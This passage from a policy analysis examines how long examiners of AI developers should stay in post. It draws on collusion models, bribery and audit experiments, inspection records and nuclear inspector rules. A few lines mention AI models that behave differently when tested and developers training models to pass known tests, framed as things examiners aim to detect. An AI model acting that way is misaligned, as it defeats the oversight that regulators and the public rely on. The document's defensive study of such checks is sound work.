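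With b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0.9, the right side is 9, so the official has a strong reason to keep the bargain. If the official has a one-in-two chance of being replaced after each round, the weight on the next round falls to 0.45 and the right side falls to 0.82. This is less than 1, so the exchange collapses.

The condition simplifies to c ≤ db, meaning that the next gift, after discounting, must be worth at least as much as today's favour costs. To break this condition in the example, the chance of replacement must exceed 44% a round, so officials can stay for only about two rounds on average. Rotation that fast is practical if a round is an annual inspection, but not if officials and developers exchange favours every week. An official who values next year at 0.9 of this one, and whose posting lasts a year on average, has a weekly d of about 0.98. The right side of the unsimplified condition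 is then about 46, so even annual rotation does little to stop the exchange of favours.

AI examiners who work closely with a developer's engineers may be in touch with them every week. Rotating these examiners every few years would do little to prevent this kind of deal, though it might still limit familiarity.

In theory, a fixed term that everyone knows in advance should work better at preventing collusion. In the last round, the official has no reason to return a favour, so the developer offers none. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. People may not reason this far ahead. Experimenters have tested related predictions with fixed and changing partners.

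The same inequality applies to honest cooperation, which Ayres and Braithwaite expected rotation to hinder. If b is early warning of a fault and c is the trouble of handling the information discreetly, rotation fast enough to stop favours may also stop the warnings. The model also assumes that each new official starts afresh, but the prospect of a later job with the developer can sway even a new official, and rotation does not remove that prospect. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make permission to take such a job depend on what the official reported than to ban all such jobs.

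### Supervisors who hide evidence and agencies that age

The economist Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchies concerns the price of collusion and has three parties. A principal, such as a government, wants work done. An agent, such as a company, does the work and knows more than the principal about how hard it was. A supervisor watches the agent and sometimes finds proof that the task was easy. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot forge it.

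The agent profits from the principal's ignorance and will pay the supervisor up to that profit to report finding nothing. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for proof as the agent would pay to suppress it. The principal can also reduce the agent's profit from secrecy, so that a smaller reward is enough. Either way, the threat of collusion costs the principal something even if no bribe is paid.

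Parts of Tirole's model fit AI oversight well if the developer is the agent and the examiner is the supervisor. An examiner can easily leave out a log of harmful answers, but rerunning the prompts would expose a fabricated one. Tirole's remedy, however, needs a principal who sets the examiner's pay. When the developer hires and pays its own auditor, no separate principal rewards the auditor for reporting bad news. It would also be hard to match what a developer could offer for silence, because delaying the release of a leading model could cost it far more than any agency pays its staff.

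Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also model a deal made before the inspection, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. They show that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Scripted tests of an AI system may meet that condition. A long investigation of a company's internal decisions probably doesn't, and an examiner could skip part of it without writing anything false.

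Models like Tirole's assume that the supervisor and agent can make a secret bargain, perhaps at some cost. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, derives that ability and its costs from repeated interaction between an interest group and an agency. The title recalls an older idea in political science, that agencies begin with energy and public support and grow protective of the industry as they age. Martimort explains this drift economically by arguing that a bargain that depends on trust takes time to develop. How far the drift goes depends on how patient the politicians, the regulator and the firm are, and on what each of them knows. The rules under which the agency works also limit the firm's influence. The risk of capture therefore grows with age under certain conditions, but capture is not inevitable.

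In this account, the agency itself ages, and replacing its staff might not reverse that. If a departing examiner introduces the successor to the developer's contacts and explains "how we do things here", the working relations that preserve useful knowledge can also preserve a collusive understanding with the developer, even after both examiners have left.

How long the head of an agency stays in office raises a similar problem. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* compares a regulator who leaves whenever a new government comes in with one who stays whoever wins, and notes that this changes which secret agreements are possible. *Regulatory Inertia* (2003) finds that independence from politicians gives regulators and interest groups more opportunities to collude, but also makes it harder for each new majority to pull policy its own way. An AI oversight body that survives elections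 would have a higher risk of collusion and more stable policy. Which effect matters more depends on how much successive governments disagree about AI, and these models take that disagreement as given.

### How long an examiner should stay

March's model leaves out collusion and familiarity, and the collusion models leave out learning. A small calculation with invented numbers can combine learning and collusion for a single examiner.

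Let N be the examiner's knowledge of a system, as a share of everything worth knowing about it. N starts at zero and grows at the rate

(1 − N)/T − sN.

The first term is learning, which slows as less remains to learn, and T sets its pace. With T = 1 and nothing going stale, the examiner knows 63% after a year and 86% after two. The second term is knowledge that goes stale, at rate s, because the system has changed. Familiarity reduces the quality of the examiner's work by f for each year in the job, so quality after t years is N − ft.

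Quality rises while the examiner learns faster than familiarity builds up, and it peaks after

ln(1/(fT))/(1/T + s) years.

With T = 1 and f = 0.1, the peak comes at 2.3 years if knowledge never goes stale (s = 0) and at 1.15 years if s = 1. The peak comes earlier when the system changes because experience with old versions loses value, while familiarity with the people who build it keeps growing.

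An oversight body gets the highest average quality over a long series of examiners by keeping each one until their quality has fallen to the average for their whole term. With s = 0, that takes 4.3 years. Replacing examiners at the 2.3-year peak would lower average quality from 0.56 to 0.49, because each successor starts from zero, while an examiner just past the peak is still much better than a beginner.

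| Assumption (T = 1, f = 0.1) | Quality peaks after | Best time to replace | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge never goes stale | 2.3 years | 4.3 years | 0.56 |
| All knowledge goes stale at rate s = 1 | 1.15 years | 2.2 years | 0.28 |
| Half goes stale at that rate, half never does | 1.8 years | 3.3 years | 0.40 |
| Never goes stale, and the successor starts with half of it | 1.6 years | 2.8 years | 0.69 |

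The third row is probably closer to AI oversight than the second, because some of what an examiner learns about a developer and its models stays useful after a new release. If half of the useful knowledge carries over from each version to the next, the best term is 3.3 years, about halfway between the second row's figure and the figure for a system that never changes. Rapid updates are therefore a weaker reason for rapid rotation than they first seem.

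Knowledge that passes between people has the opposite effect. In the last row, each successor starts with half of what there is to know because of good files and a proper handover. Replacing people then loses less knowledge, so the best term gets shorter and average quality rises by almost a quarter.

The calculation is crude in several ways. It assumes that familiarity causes a steady loss, when an examiner may stay alert for years and then suddenly stop checking. It covers one person working alone, although a team with staggered terms would always have someone experienced. It also represents newcomers only as lacking knowledge, whereas in March's model their different beliefs are valuable from the first day. Including that benefit would shorten the best term length.

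The result is also very sensitive to f, whose value for AI examiners is unknown. If knowledge never goes stale, the best term is about ten years when f is 0.02 and two years when f is 0.3. Studies of inspectors in other fields have measured how detection changes with tenure, and estimating f from them would be better than guessing.

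## Experiments on rotating officials and auditors

It is hard to tell from an agency's history whether rotation reduces corruption, because bribes are secret and governments tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful. Experimenters can avoid both problems by recording every bribe and controlling who meets whom.

### Abbink's bribery game

In June 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in posts at risk of corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Each pair of players consisted of a "firm" and an "official", although the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. A round had three steps:

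1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, or nothing. Making an offer cost the firm a fee of 2 talers.
2. The official accepted or refused. An official who accepted received three times what the firm gave up, but there was a 0.3% chance that both players would be expelled and lose all their earnings.
3. The official made an honest decision or a harmful one. The honest decision paid each of them 36 talers. The harmful one paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

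If the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts and returns the favour, both finish the round with 48 talers instead of 36. But an official who keeps the bribe and decides honestly gets 54 and leaves the firm with 28. A firm that expects this will offer nothing. In theory, firms in fixed pairs should also offer nothing, because players knew the game would end after 30 rounds.

Abbink had 54 people, mostly students, play each round with a partner chosen at random from a group of three firms and three officials. The players did not know the groups were so small. For comparison, Abbink used 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and software.

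| | Fixed pairs | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra talers a firm offered after a harmful decision, compared with after an honest one | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| Average earnings per player per round (talers) | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Rotation reduced the average bribe by 44% and harmful decisions by two thirds. The experiment did not randomly assign students to fixed or changing partners, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the reduction, though probably not most of it. The published version, Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reaches the same conclusion.

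Officials who were rotated were about as willing to accept a bribe as those in fixed pairs, but they were less likely to do what the firm had paid for.

The behaviour of the fixed pairs also casts doubt on the theory that a known end date prevents collusion. They kept exchanging favours even though they knew when the game would end, and their average offers, if anything, rose over the 30 rounds. An oversight body probably shouldn't rely on fixed terms alone to stop examiners and developers from exchanging favours.

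Firms offered more after a harmful decision even when they were about to be paired with a new partner. A company that has found one examiner easy to influence may well try the same approach with the next one.

### Later bribery experiments

Most later versions of the game suggest that rotation affects officials' behaviour more reliably than firms' behaviour. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. These officials could not keep the money and still decide honestly, an option that had made the officials in Abbink's game unreliable. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

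Firms kept making offers that officials rarely accepted, which seems odd. Fisar and colleagues point out that this is consistent with a "quantal response equilibrium", in which people make mistakes, but less often when they have more to lose. *Anti-corruption policies in the lab* (2015) describes a Czech experiment with a similar result: offers did not change, but officials accepted them less often. The paper may be an earlier account of the same work, so it adds little independent support.

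Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, ran bribery experiments in both countries. In each, officials who had taken a bribe were less likely to return the favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. German firms seemed to anticipate this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The effect on Chinese firms was not statistically significant. Bühren discusses social norms of trust and reciprocity as a possible reason for the difference.

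*Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) contradicts Abbink. In the experiment it describes, another Czech modification of the game, bribery was less common without rotation. The researchers also varied the number of rounds between rotations, since no real agency can give a firm a new official at every meeting, but the interval made no difference. Because rotation didn't reduce bribery in their version, this result is poor evidence about how often an agency should rotate its staff.

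Rotation may be more useful when combined with other measures. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 29 randomised studies, 25 of them in laboratories. Higher penalties and a greater risk of detection reduced corruption more than organisational and cultural reforms, which include rotation and had no statistically significant effect overall. However, offering leniency to people who report corruption worked better when rotation also limited contact between the two sides. Mugellini and colleagues caution that organisational reforms may take longer to work than a laboratory session allows.

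### Auditors who expect to be rehired

Even without a bribe, an auditor may bias a report to keep a client. In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) had participants play managers and auditors with a retention rule, a rotation rule, both or neither. A retention rule makes a company keep its auditor for a set time, so that a manager cannot dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome report.

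Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour in the two versions with a rotation rule than in the two without. The retention rule alone was therefore less effective than rotation, perhaps because an auditor who is safe from dismissal now still hopes to be rehired later.

Without a rotation rule, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for several periods. These auditors wrote more favourable reports, but the managers who kept them also invested more. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about losing this kind of benefit from long relationships. In AI oversight, the equivalent would be a developer that shares more information with examiners it knows. More investment is not a benefit if the developer uses it to release a dangerous system sooner.

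### When rotation reduces scrutiny

Knowing someone well can make an examiner more suspicious as well as more trusting. *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015) tested whether the effect of rotation depends on the question an auditor is trying to answer. Auditors with an "honesty frame" assessed how likely a manager's claims were to be true, while those with a "sceptical frame" assessed how likely the claims were to be false. These questions are logically equivalent because the two probabilities add up to one.

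Participants played in anonymous pairs over a computer network. The manager chose aggressive or conservative financial reporting and could make nonbinding claims about that choice. The auditor decided whether to believe the claims and chose a cheap or an expensive audit. A cheap audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worst if the manager had reported aggressively. For the manager, aggressive reporting paid best against a cheap audit and worst against an expensive one.

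With these payoffs, neither side can safely make the same choice every time. If the auditor always pays for an expensive audit, the manager does best to report conservatively, and the expense is wasted. If the auditor then switches to cheap audits, the manager does best to report aggressively. The auditor therefore has to keep judging what the manager is likely to do.

Rotation improved the audits under the honesty frame, because auditors who stayed with one manager became too trusting, but it made them worse under the sceptical frame. Bowlin and colleagues explain why in a shorter account, *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*. Long acquaintance makes auditors more confident in their judgement and gives them more material to support whichever possibility they have in mind. Long-serving auditors who ask themselves whether a manager is lying can think of reasons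 to suspect it, so they check more carefully. Newcomers who ask the same question know much less about the manager, so they find it harder to imagine the lie and are more likely to choose the cheap audit.

The main strength of this experiment is random assignment. In real companies, auditors tend to drop aggressive clients and aggressive clients tend to change auditors, so long relationships can look better than they are. In the laboratory, aggressive managers were no more likely to end up in one condition than another. Still, this is a single experiment, and Bowlin and colleagues published a one-page correction to it in 2024.

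Bowlin and colleagues suggest that encouraging a sceptical frame may be a cheaper way to improve audits than requiring rotation. Their results support this for auditors who stay, but the advantage of scepticism disappeared, and even reversed, when auditors rotated. Yet they also recommended, in advice published by the Isenberg School of Management, that newly rotated auditors be extra vigilant and perhaps concentrate on disproving managers' claims. This is puzzling because newcomers would be adopting the frame that helped them least in the experiment. The advice might still work if they also had their predecessors' files, which would give them some reasons for suspicion.

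Red teams usually start from the sceptical question of how an AI system could fail, while auditors may have to decide whether a developer's claim is true. If the result carries over to AI oversight, rotating auditors who check claims would do more good than rotating red-teamers. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI examiners.

An oversight body might also rotate examiners to win public confidence. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* reports experiments with non-professional investors. One experiment compared replacing the whole audit firm every five years with replacing only the partner in charge, and the investors' beliefs did not differ significantly between the two. If the public sees AI examiners the same way, an oversight body could replace the person in charge and keep the rest of the team, with its files and tools, without looking less independent.

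### The Gujarat pollution trial

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state's regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The trial lasted two years and introduced several changes together:

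- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Other plants said they paid about 24,000, which was too little to cover proper sampling and laboratory tests.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
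- In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the original system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. Auditors reported that 7% of plants in the comparison group exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform reduced such false readings by about 80%.

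Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving to the new scheme. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear that the regulator would shut them down. A few very high readings in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

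The trial changed who chose and paid the auditor, and it did not isolate the effect of tenure. The original rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reporting was widespread. Under the reform, the researchers drew a new auditor for each plant every year, according to *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, published by the IGC, a research centre that helped fund the trial. Tenure therefore probably became shorter at the same time as the changes to who chose and paid the auditor.

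Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, but two non-randomised comparisons suggest that checks and rewards can improve reporting without a change in tenure. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. In the comparison group, auditors became more accurate after someone had recently re-measured one of their plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

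Most AI developers also choose and pay their outside auditors. Adding a three-year limit to that arrangement would reproduce the rules that failed in Gujarat. Random repeat checks look more promising, but the second team would need access to the version that the first one tested. If a system undergoes six material changes a year at random times, there is a 15% chance that it will change in the ten days between an audit and a repeat check. Without the original version, neither side could tell a false report from a real change.

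Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and issued a revised audit scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, another funder. The gains are less certain to last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year trial was unlikely to reveal.

### Tasks that take little time to learn

These experiments are better evidence about incentives than about whether rotation is worthwhile overall, because hardly any of the work depended on accumulated knowledge. In Abbink's laboratory, players could master the game during a short introduction, and 30 rounds took less than an hour. Gujarat's auditors had a harder job, but they measured a set list of pollutants by standard procedures and filled in a standard report. A competent newcomer could do this almost as well as someone who had visited the plant for years. Abbink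 acknowledges that the bribery experiment leaves out the cost of training new officials and their weaker grasp of current cases.

In the earlier calculation of how long an examiner should stay, the best term was 4.3 years for an examiner who took a year to learn most of the job. If the examiner could learn the same amount in four days, the best term would be about five months. An experiment with a task that is quick to learn will therefore tend to favour rapid rotation, even if familiarity does no more harm in the experiment than elsewhere.

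Bowlin and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, since their auditors could learn how a particular manager behaved. That modest experience was enough for rotation to reduce scrutiny when auditors were looking for dishonesty. AI examiners have far more to learn, including which attacks have worked on earlier versions and how a developer makes decisions about safety. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing.

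## Inspection records: what changes when the same inspector returns

Inspection agencies record who visited each site and what they reported. Researchers have used these records to study what happens as an inspector gets to know a site. The records cover real work and far more visits than any laboratory experiment, but the agencies did not assign inspectors at random.

### Florida restaurants, 2003 to 2010

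Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. Routine visits were unannounced, and inspectors checked 55 items. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. They also reported 37% more critical violations.

An average inspection found 1.62 critical violations. The number jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on that inspector's second visit, and then barely changed until another new inspector came. Jin and Lee estimate that an inspector reported about 0.29 fewer critical violations on the second visit than on the first, but only 0.013 fewer on the third than on the second.

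There is little sign that Florida sent new inspectors to its dirtiest restaurants. Restaurants with more violations at the last inspection were, if anything, slightly less likely to get a new inspector at the next. Inspectors mostly covered areas near their homes, and restaurants often got a new inspector because someone had left or joined the local team. The gap remained when Jin and Lee relied only on changes of inspector linked to these departures and hirings, which no restaurant could influence.

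Jin and Lee also considered capture, which they think is unlikely because restaurants had little to gain. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch of the agency set the amount (an average of $861), and the restaurant could appeal. They also argue that a restaurant willing to pay a bribe would do so on the first visit. That argument is less convincing, since trust between the two sides may take time to develop. The timing of the drop is better evidence. Reports should have softened over several visits if inspectors were growing closer to restaurant owners, but nearly all of the drop came at the second visit. It is harder to rule out that inspectors were mildly reluctant to write up someone they had already met.

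Jin and Lee offer two other explanations. One is that restaurants learn an inspector's priorities. If an inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the restaurant scrubs the bathroom and neglects the fridge. A successor with the opposite priorities then finds plenty to report. The other is that inspectors pay less attention when they return. On a first visit they have to look everywhere, because their predecessor's report is mostly yes-or-no answers and doesn't describe the restaurant's layout. On a return visit they can go straight to the problems they found last time.

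To separate the two, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was across all the restaurants they visited. If restaurants tailor their efforts to the inspector they expect, they should do especially badly when the newcomer is much stricter. But a newcomer who was 65% stricter than the last inspector found only 1.9% more critical violations than if the restaurant had expected the change. The other two categories of violation showed either no such effect or the opposite effect. After allowing for differences between inspectors, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector would have on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this difference to attention, which would explain between 48% and 67% of the original gap.

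Nobody watched the inspectors at work, so "attention" is a label for the difference that the other explanations didn't account for. Some of that difference could come from tailoring to particular items on the list. But when Jin and Lee looked separately at four items that inspectors often cited, newcomers reported 4% to 17% more violations of each.

The earlier calculation of how long an examiner should stay assumed a steady loss of 10% a year from familiarity. In Florida, most of the loss came at once. Each further visit then reduced reported violations by only 0.7% to 1.8%, or roughly 1% to 4% a year at two visits a year. The earlier calculation gave a best term of about ten years when the loss was a steady 2% a year.

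Rotating inspectors occasionally would recover little of the initial drop in findings. Suppose a first visit finds 15% more than any later one. An agency that changes inspectors after every visit gains the full 15%, one that changes them after every fourth visit gains about 4% on average, and one that changes them every seven years gains about 1%.

Jin and Lee simulated near-constant rotation by assigning inspectors at random within each district. Newcomers would then make over 80% of the visits, up from 27%, and reported violations would rise by 11% to 18%. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have an effect 12 to 17 times as large. This shows how much the results depend on who carries out the inspection, though matching the strictest inspector isn't a sensible aim if that inspector is recording trivial violations.

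### Recalls of medical devices

A low count of violations can mean a clean kitchen or a careless inspector. Product recalls are a better outcome to study because they happen after the inspection and don't depend directly on what the inspector chose to record. They also show whether faults reached the public. But they are still an imperfect measure, because companies start most recalls themselves and a scrupulous company may recall more products than a careless one.

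Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tracked recalls from US medical device plants after Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*. The data covered 4,767 inspections, 2,863 recalls and 2,244 plants over seven years, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). The risk of a later recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first, whatever the inspection had concluded. Inspection results predicted recalls well at first but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning.

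The 57% is much less certain than the 21%. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones.

If FDA managers tend to send investigators back to plants that worry them, more recalls will follow repeat visits even if returning investigators are just as attentive, because those plants were worse to begin with. Ball and colleagues controlled for each plant's recalls over the previous three years and the kinds of product it made. The result also held when they controlled for lasting differences between investigators. Neither recent recalls nor the result of the last inspection predicted whether the next investigator would already know the plant. However, plants whose devices needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval tended to get investigators who knew them better. Assignment was therefore not random,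 and managers may have acted on concerns that the data didn't capture.

The risk of a recall rose more steeply with repeat visits by the same investigator when the inspection had found nothing that required action, which suggests that returning investigators were missing problems. If the extra recalls happened because investigators who knew a plant found deeper faults and prompted the company to recall its products, they should mostly have followed inspections that went badly. Siemsen, quoted by INFORMS, suggests that familiarity between managers and investigators may let a plant relax its standards.

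According to INFORMS, rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. The estimate assumes that repeat visits by the same investigator cause the additional recalls, and it doesn't account for any knowledge of the plants that the FDA would lose. The 20% also looks high. Only a third of the inspections were repeat visits, and most of those were second visits, which had a 21% higher risk of recall. If recalls were spread evenly across inspections, removing the extra risk would prevent only about 10% of them. Preventing 20% would require recalls to be concentrated at the plants that investigators had revisited.

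### Experience of the job and experience of the site

An inspector who has spent ten years visiting different factories knows the job well but may know nothing about the next factory. Many arguments about tenure don't distinguish between experience of the job and experience of a particular factory.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) separates familiarity with a factory from general experience and training, using the records of a large company that audits working conditions for well-known brands. It compares audits of the same factory, drawing on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Teams reported fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. They reported more when they included someone who had worked for the auditing company longer or had taken more of its training courses. Each extra year of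 service added fewer reported violations than the one before. Teams also reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, which fits the results from Gujarat.

Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that experience teaches "tricks of the trade", such as how to detect child labour when no children are present on the day of the audit. An auditor can use that skill at any factory. For an AI examiner, the equivalent might be knowing how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Rotating examiners between developers preserves this skill, but dismissing them after a fixed term does not.

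Experience in the job doesn't always help. Restaurant inspectors in Florida reported 18% to 27% more violations during their first 30 inspections than later. Short and colleagues cite older research in which new government inspectors applied the rules strictly and experienced ones ignored violations they thought harmless, which may explain some of the difference. Learning a 55-item restaurant checklist is also easier than learning to uncover a falsified payroll. In the device study, an investigator's experience at other plants made little difference to the risk of recalls.

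There seems to be no good statistical study showing that an inspector's experience of a particular site improves detection. The closest result is in the appendix to the device study. In 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, the investigator had also made the plant's previous inspection. In the other 423, somebody else had inspected the plant in between. Each consecutive return was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher, and each return after a colleague's visit with a risk about 40% lower.

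One possible reason is that inspectors kept useful knowledge of the plant, while the interruption stopped them and the managers from settling into a routine. The colleague may also have found the problems. The result comes from an additional analysis of a fairly small group, so it justifies testing alternating inspectors but doesn't prove that alternation works. Ball and colleagues propose such "sequencing" as an alternative to full rotation.

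Interviews more directly support the value of knowing a site. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for the US Congress, spoke to 21 inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants. GAO's 1983 report, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, found that they generally needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant because designs and operating procedures differed. Some said that faults that seemed isolated early in their stay later formed patterns, which led them to deeper problems.

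GAO did not choose these inspectors at random, and they had an interest in staying, since a compulsory move would have cost them an average of $7,700. Still, their account is plausible, and it describes a kind of learning that the statistical studies could hardly have detected. Florida's inspectors visited several restaurants a day and each restaurant about twice a year, so even after four visits they had spent very little time in any one kitchen.

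### The nuclear inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, much of it reading records. Residents can watch the work and respond quickly to an incident. Congress worried from the start that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with a plant's staff, so the NRC limited how long they could stay.

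The limit has changed five times. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) covers the history up to 1997, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest change.

| Year | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear of lost objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
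| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's advice that forced moves would waste expertise |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look, and experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years, at first as a trial | Savings on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty filling posts |

Money and staffing explain most of the extensions. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, June 2025) supported the ten-year limit because compulsory moves made it hard to fill posts in the communities around the plants. The Commission ordered a review of only the change's effect on recruitment and retention, which won't show whether inspectors in their ninth year find fewer faults than those in their second.

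A maximum stay also shows little about how long inspectors stay. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, ordinary residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. More than a fifth of resident inspectors had left the programme in the previous year. If learning a plant takes one to two years, many residents were still learning theirs. The NRC had more reason to worry about losing experience than about inspectors staying too long.

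In 2024 the NRC also began to allow repeat assignments to the same plant, sometimes without a break, depending on factors such as whether other qualified candidates were available. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigated a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, spent several years on work involving its owner and then taken a post at the owner's neighbouring plant. NRC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2025) concluded that the assignment broke no rule but that the agency's guidance on objectivity was inconsistent.

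The NRC supplements the limit with other rules. It discourages residents from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships (NRC, 2022). At nuclear fuel facilities, residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and an outgoing inspector typically has about three months to hand over to a successor (NRC, 2026). The handover protects the agency's knowledge of the site, while the week away gives inspectors something to compare it with. One resident had told GAO that seeing other plants helped in judging how clean a plant ought to be. In its assessment for 2025, the NRC gave separate scores for objectivity through varied experience and for continuity of staffing. Both fell short, the first because of a government shutdown and the second because of vacancies.

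Some comparable agencies see no need to limit how long an inspector stays at one site. NRC's *Benchmarking* found that most of the Department of Energy's on-site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board abolished its limit in 2022 after deciding that keeping posts filled mattered more. None of the agencies the NRC consulted was concerned about its employees' objectivity.

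That is weak evidence that long stays do no harm. The NRC defines objectivity as having no bias for or against a plant's operator, and an impartial inspector can still stop noticing things. Complaints and disciplinary records might reveal favouritism, but not a fault that nobody looked for. To detect missed faults, an agency would have to compare what long-serving inspectors and newcomers find under the same conditions.

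### Inattention, adaptation and capture

The statistical studies agree that something is lost when the same inspector returns, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

If the problem is that an honest examiner looks in too few places, frequent rotation would help, but it would lose everything the examiner has learned about the site. Making returning examiners recheck some randomly chosen areas that passed last time, or alternating two examiners, may lose less of that knowledge. An AI oversight body with two teams could assign each to a different developer and swap them after every major release. Both teams would then know both developers, and neither would assess the same one twice in a row.

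If the inspected organisation adapts to its examiner, a new examiner will help only if they ask different questions. A successor who reuses a test that the developer has already trained its model to pass will get the same misleading result. An oversight body can also avoid telling developers which examiner is coming next, so that they have to prepare for what any of the examiners might check.

Addressing capture requires changing incentives, as the Gujarat trial did. For AI systems, repeat checks would have to cover more than what the examiner reported, because a captured examiner can leave a finding out.

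These causes are easier to tell apart in AI oversight because a developer can preserve an exact version of a system, whereas a kitchen changes between visits. An oversight body could have a returning examiner and a newcomer test the same version independently, then compare their findings. Faults that only the newcomer finds would point to inattention or capture, and the returning examiner's test logs could help distinguish the two. If a fault appears in the logs but not in the report, the examiner saw it and left it out. If both examiners pass the system on the usual tests but it fails new ones, the developer has probably adapted to the tests. Faults that only the returning examiner finds would show how much knowing the system helps.

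## Auditor rotation rules in finance and in AI law

Well before anyone proposed outside audits of AI developers, governments began limiting how long a financial auditor may serve the same company. A financial auditor checks whether a company's published accounts can be trusted. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and most AI developers do the same. Recent AI laws and bills include several auditor independence rules from finance, but only some of the laws and bills also limit auditors' tenure.

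### Replacing the partner or the whole firm

An audit firm puts a lead partner in charge of each client's audit and has a review partner check the work. Under partner rotation, the firm keeps the client but must replace both partners. Most of the team can stay, along with its files and software. Under firm rotation, the client must hire a different firm, which brings its own staff and methods. The old firm keeps its working papers, although its successor can usually ask to read some of them.

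The United States requires partner rotation, and Congress tightened the rule in 2002 after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Lead and review partners must now leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Previously, a lead partner could serve for seven years and return after two. The European Union requires firm rotation, which means a listed company must generally change its audit firm after ten years, though member states may allow up to 20 if the company invites competing bids.

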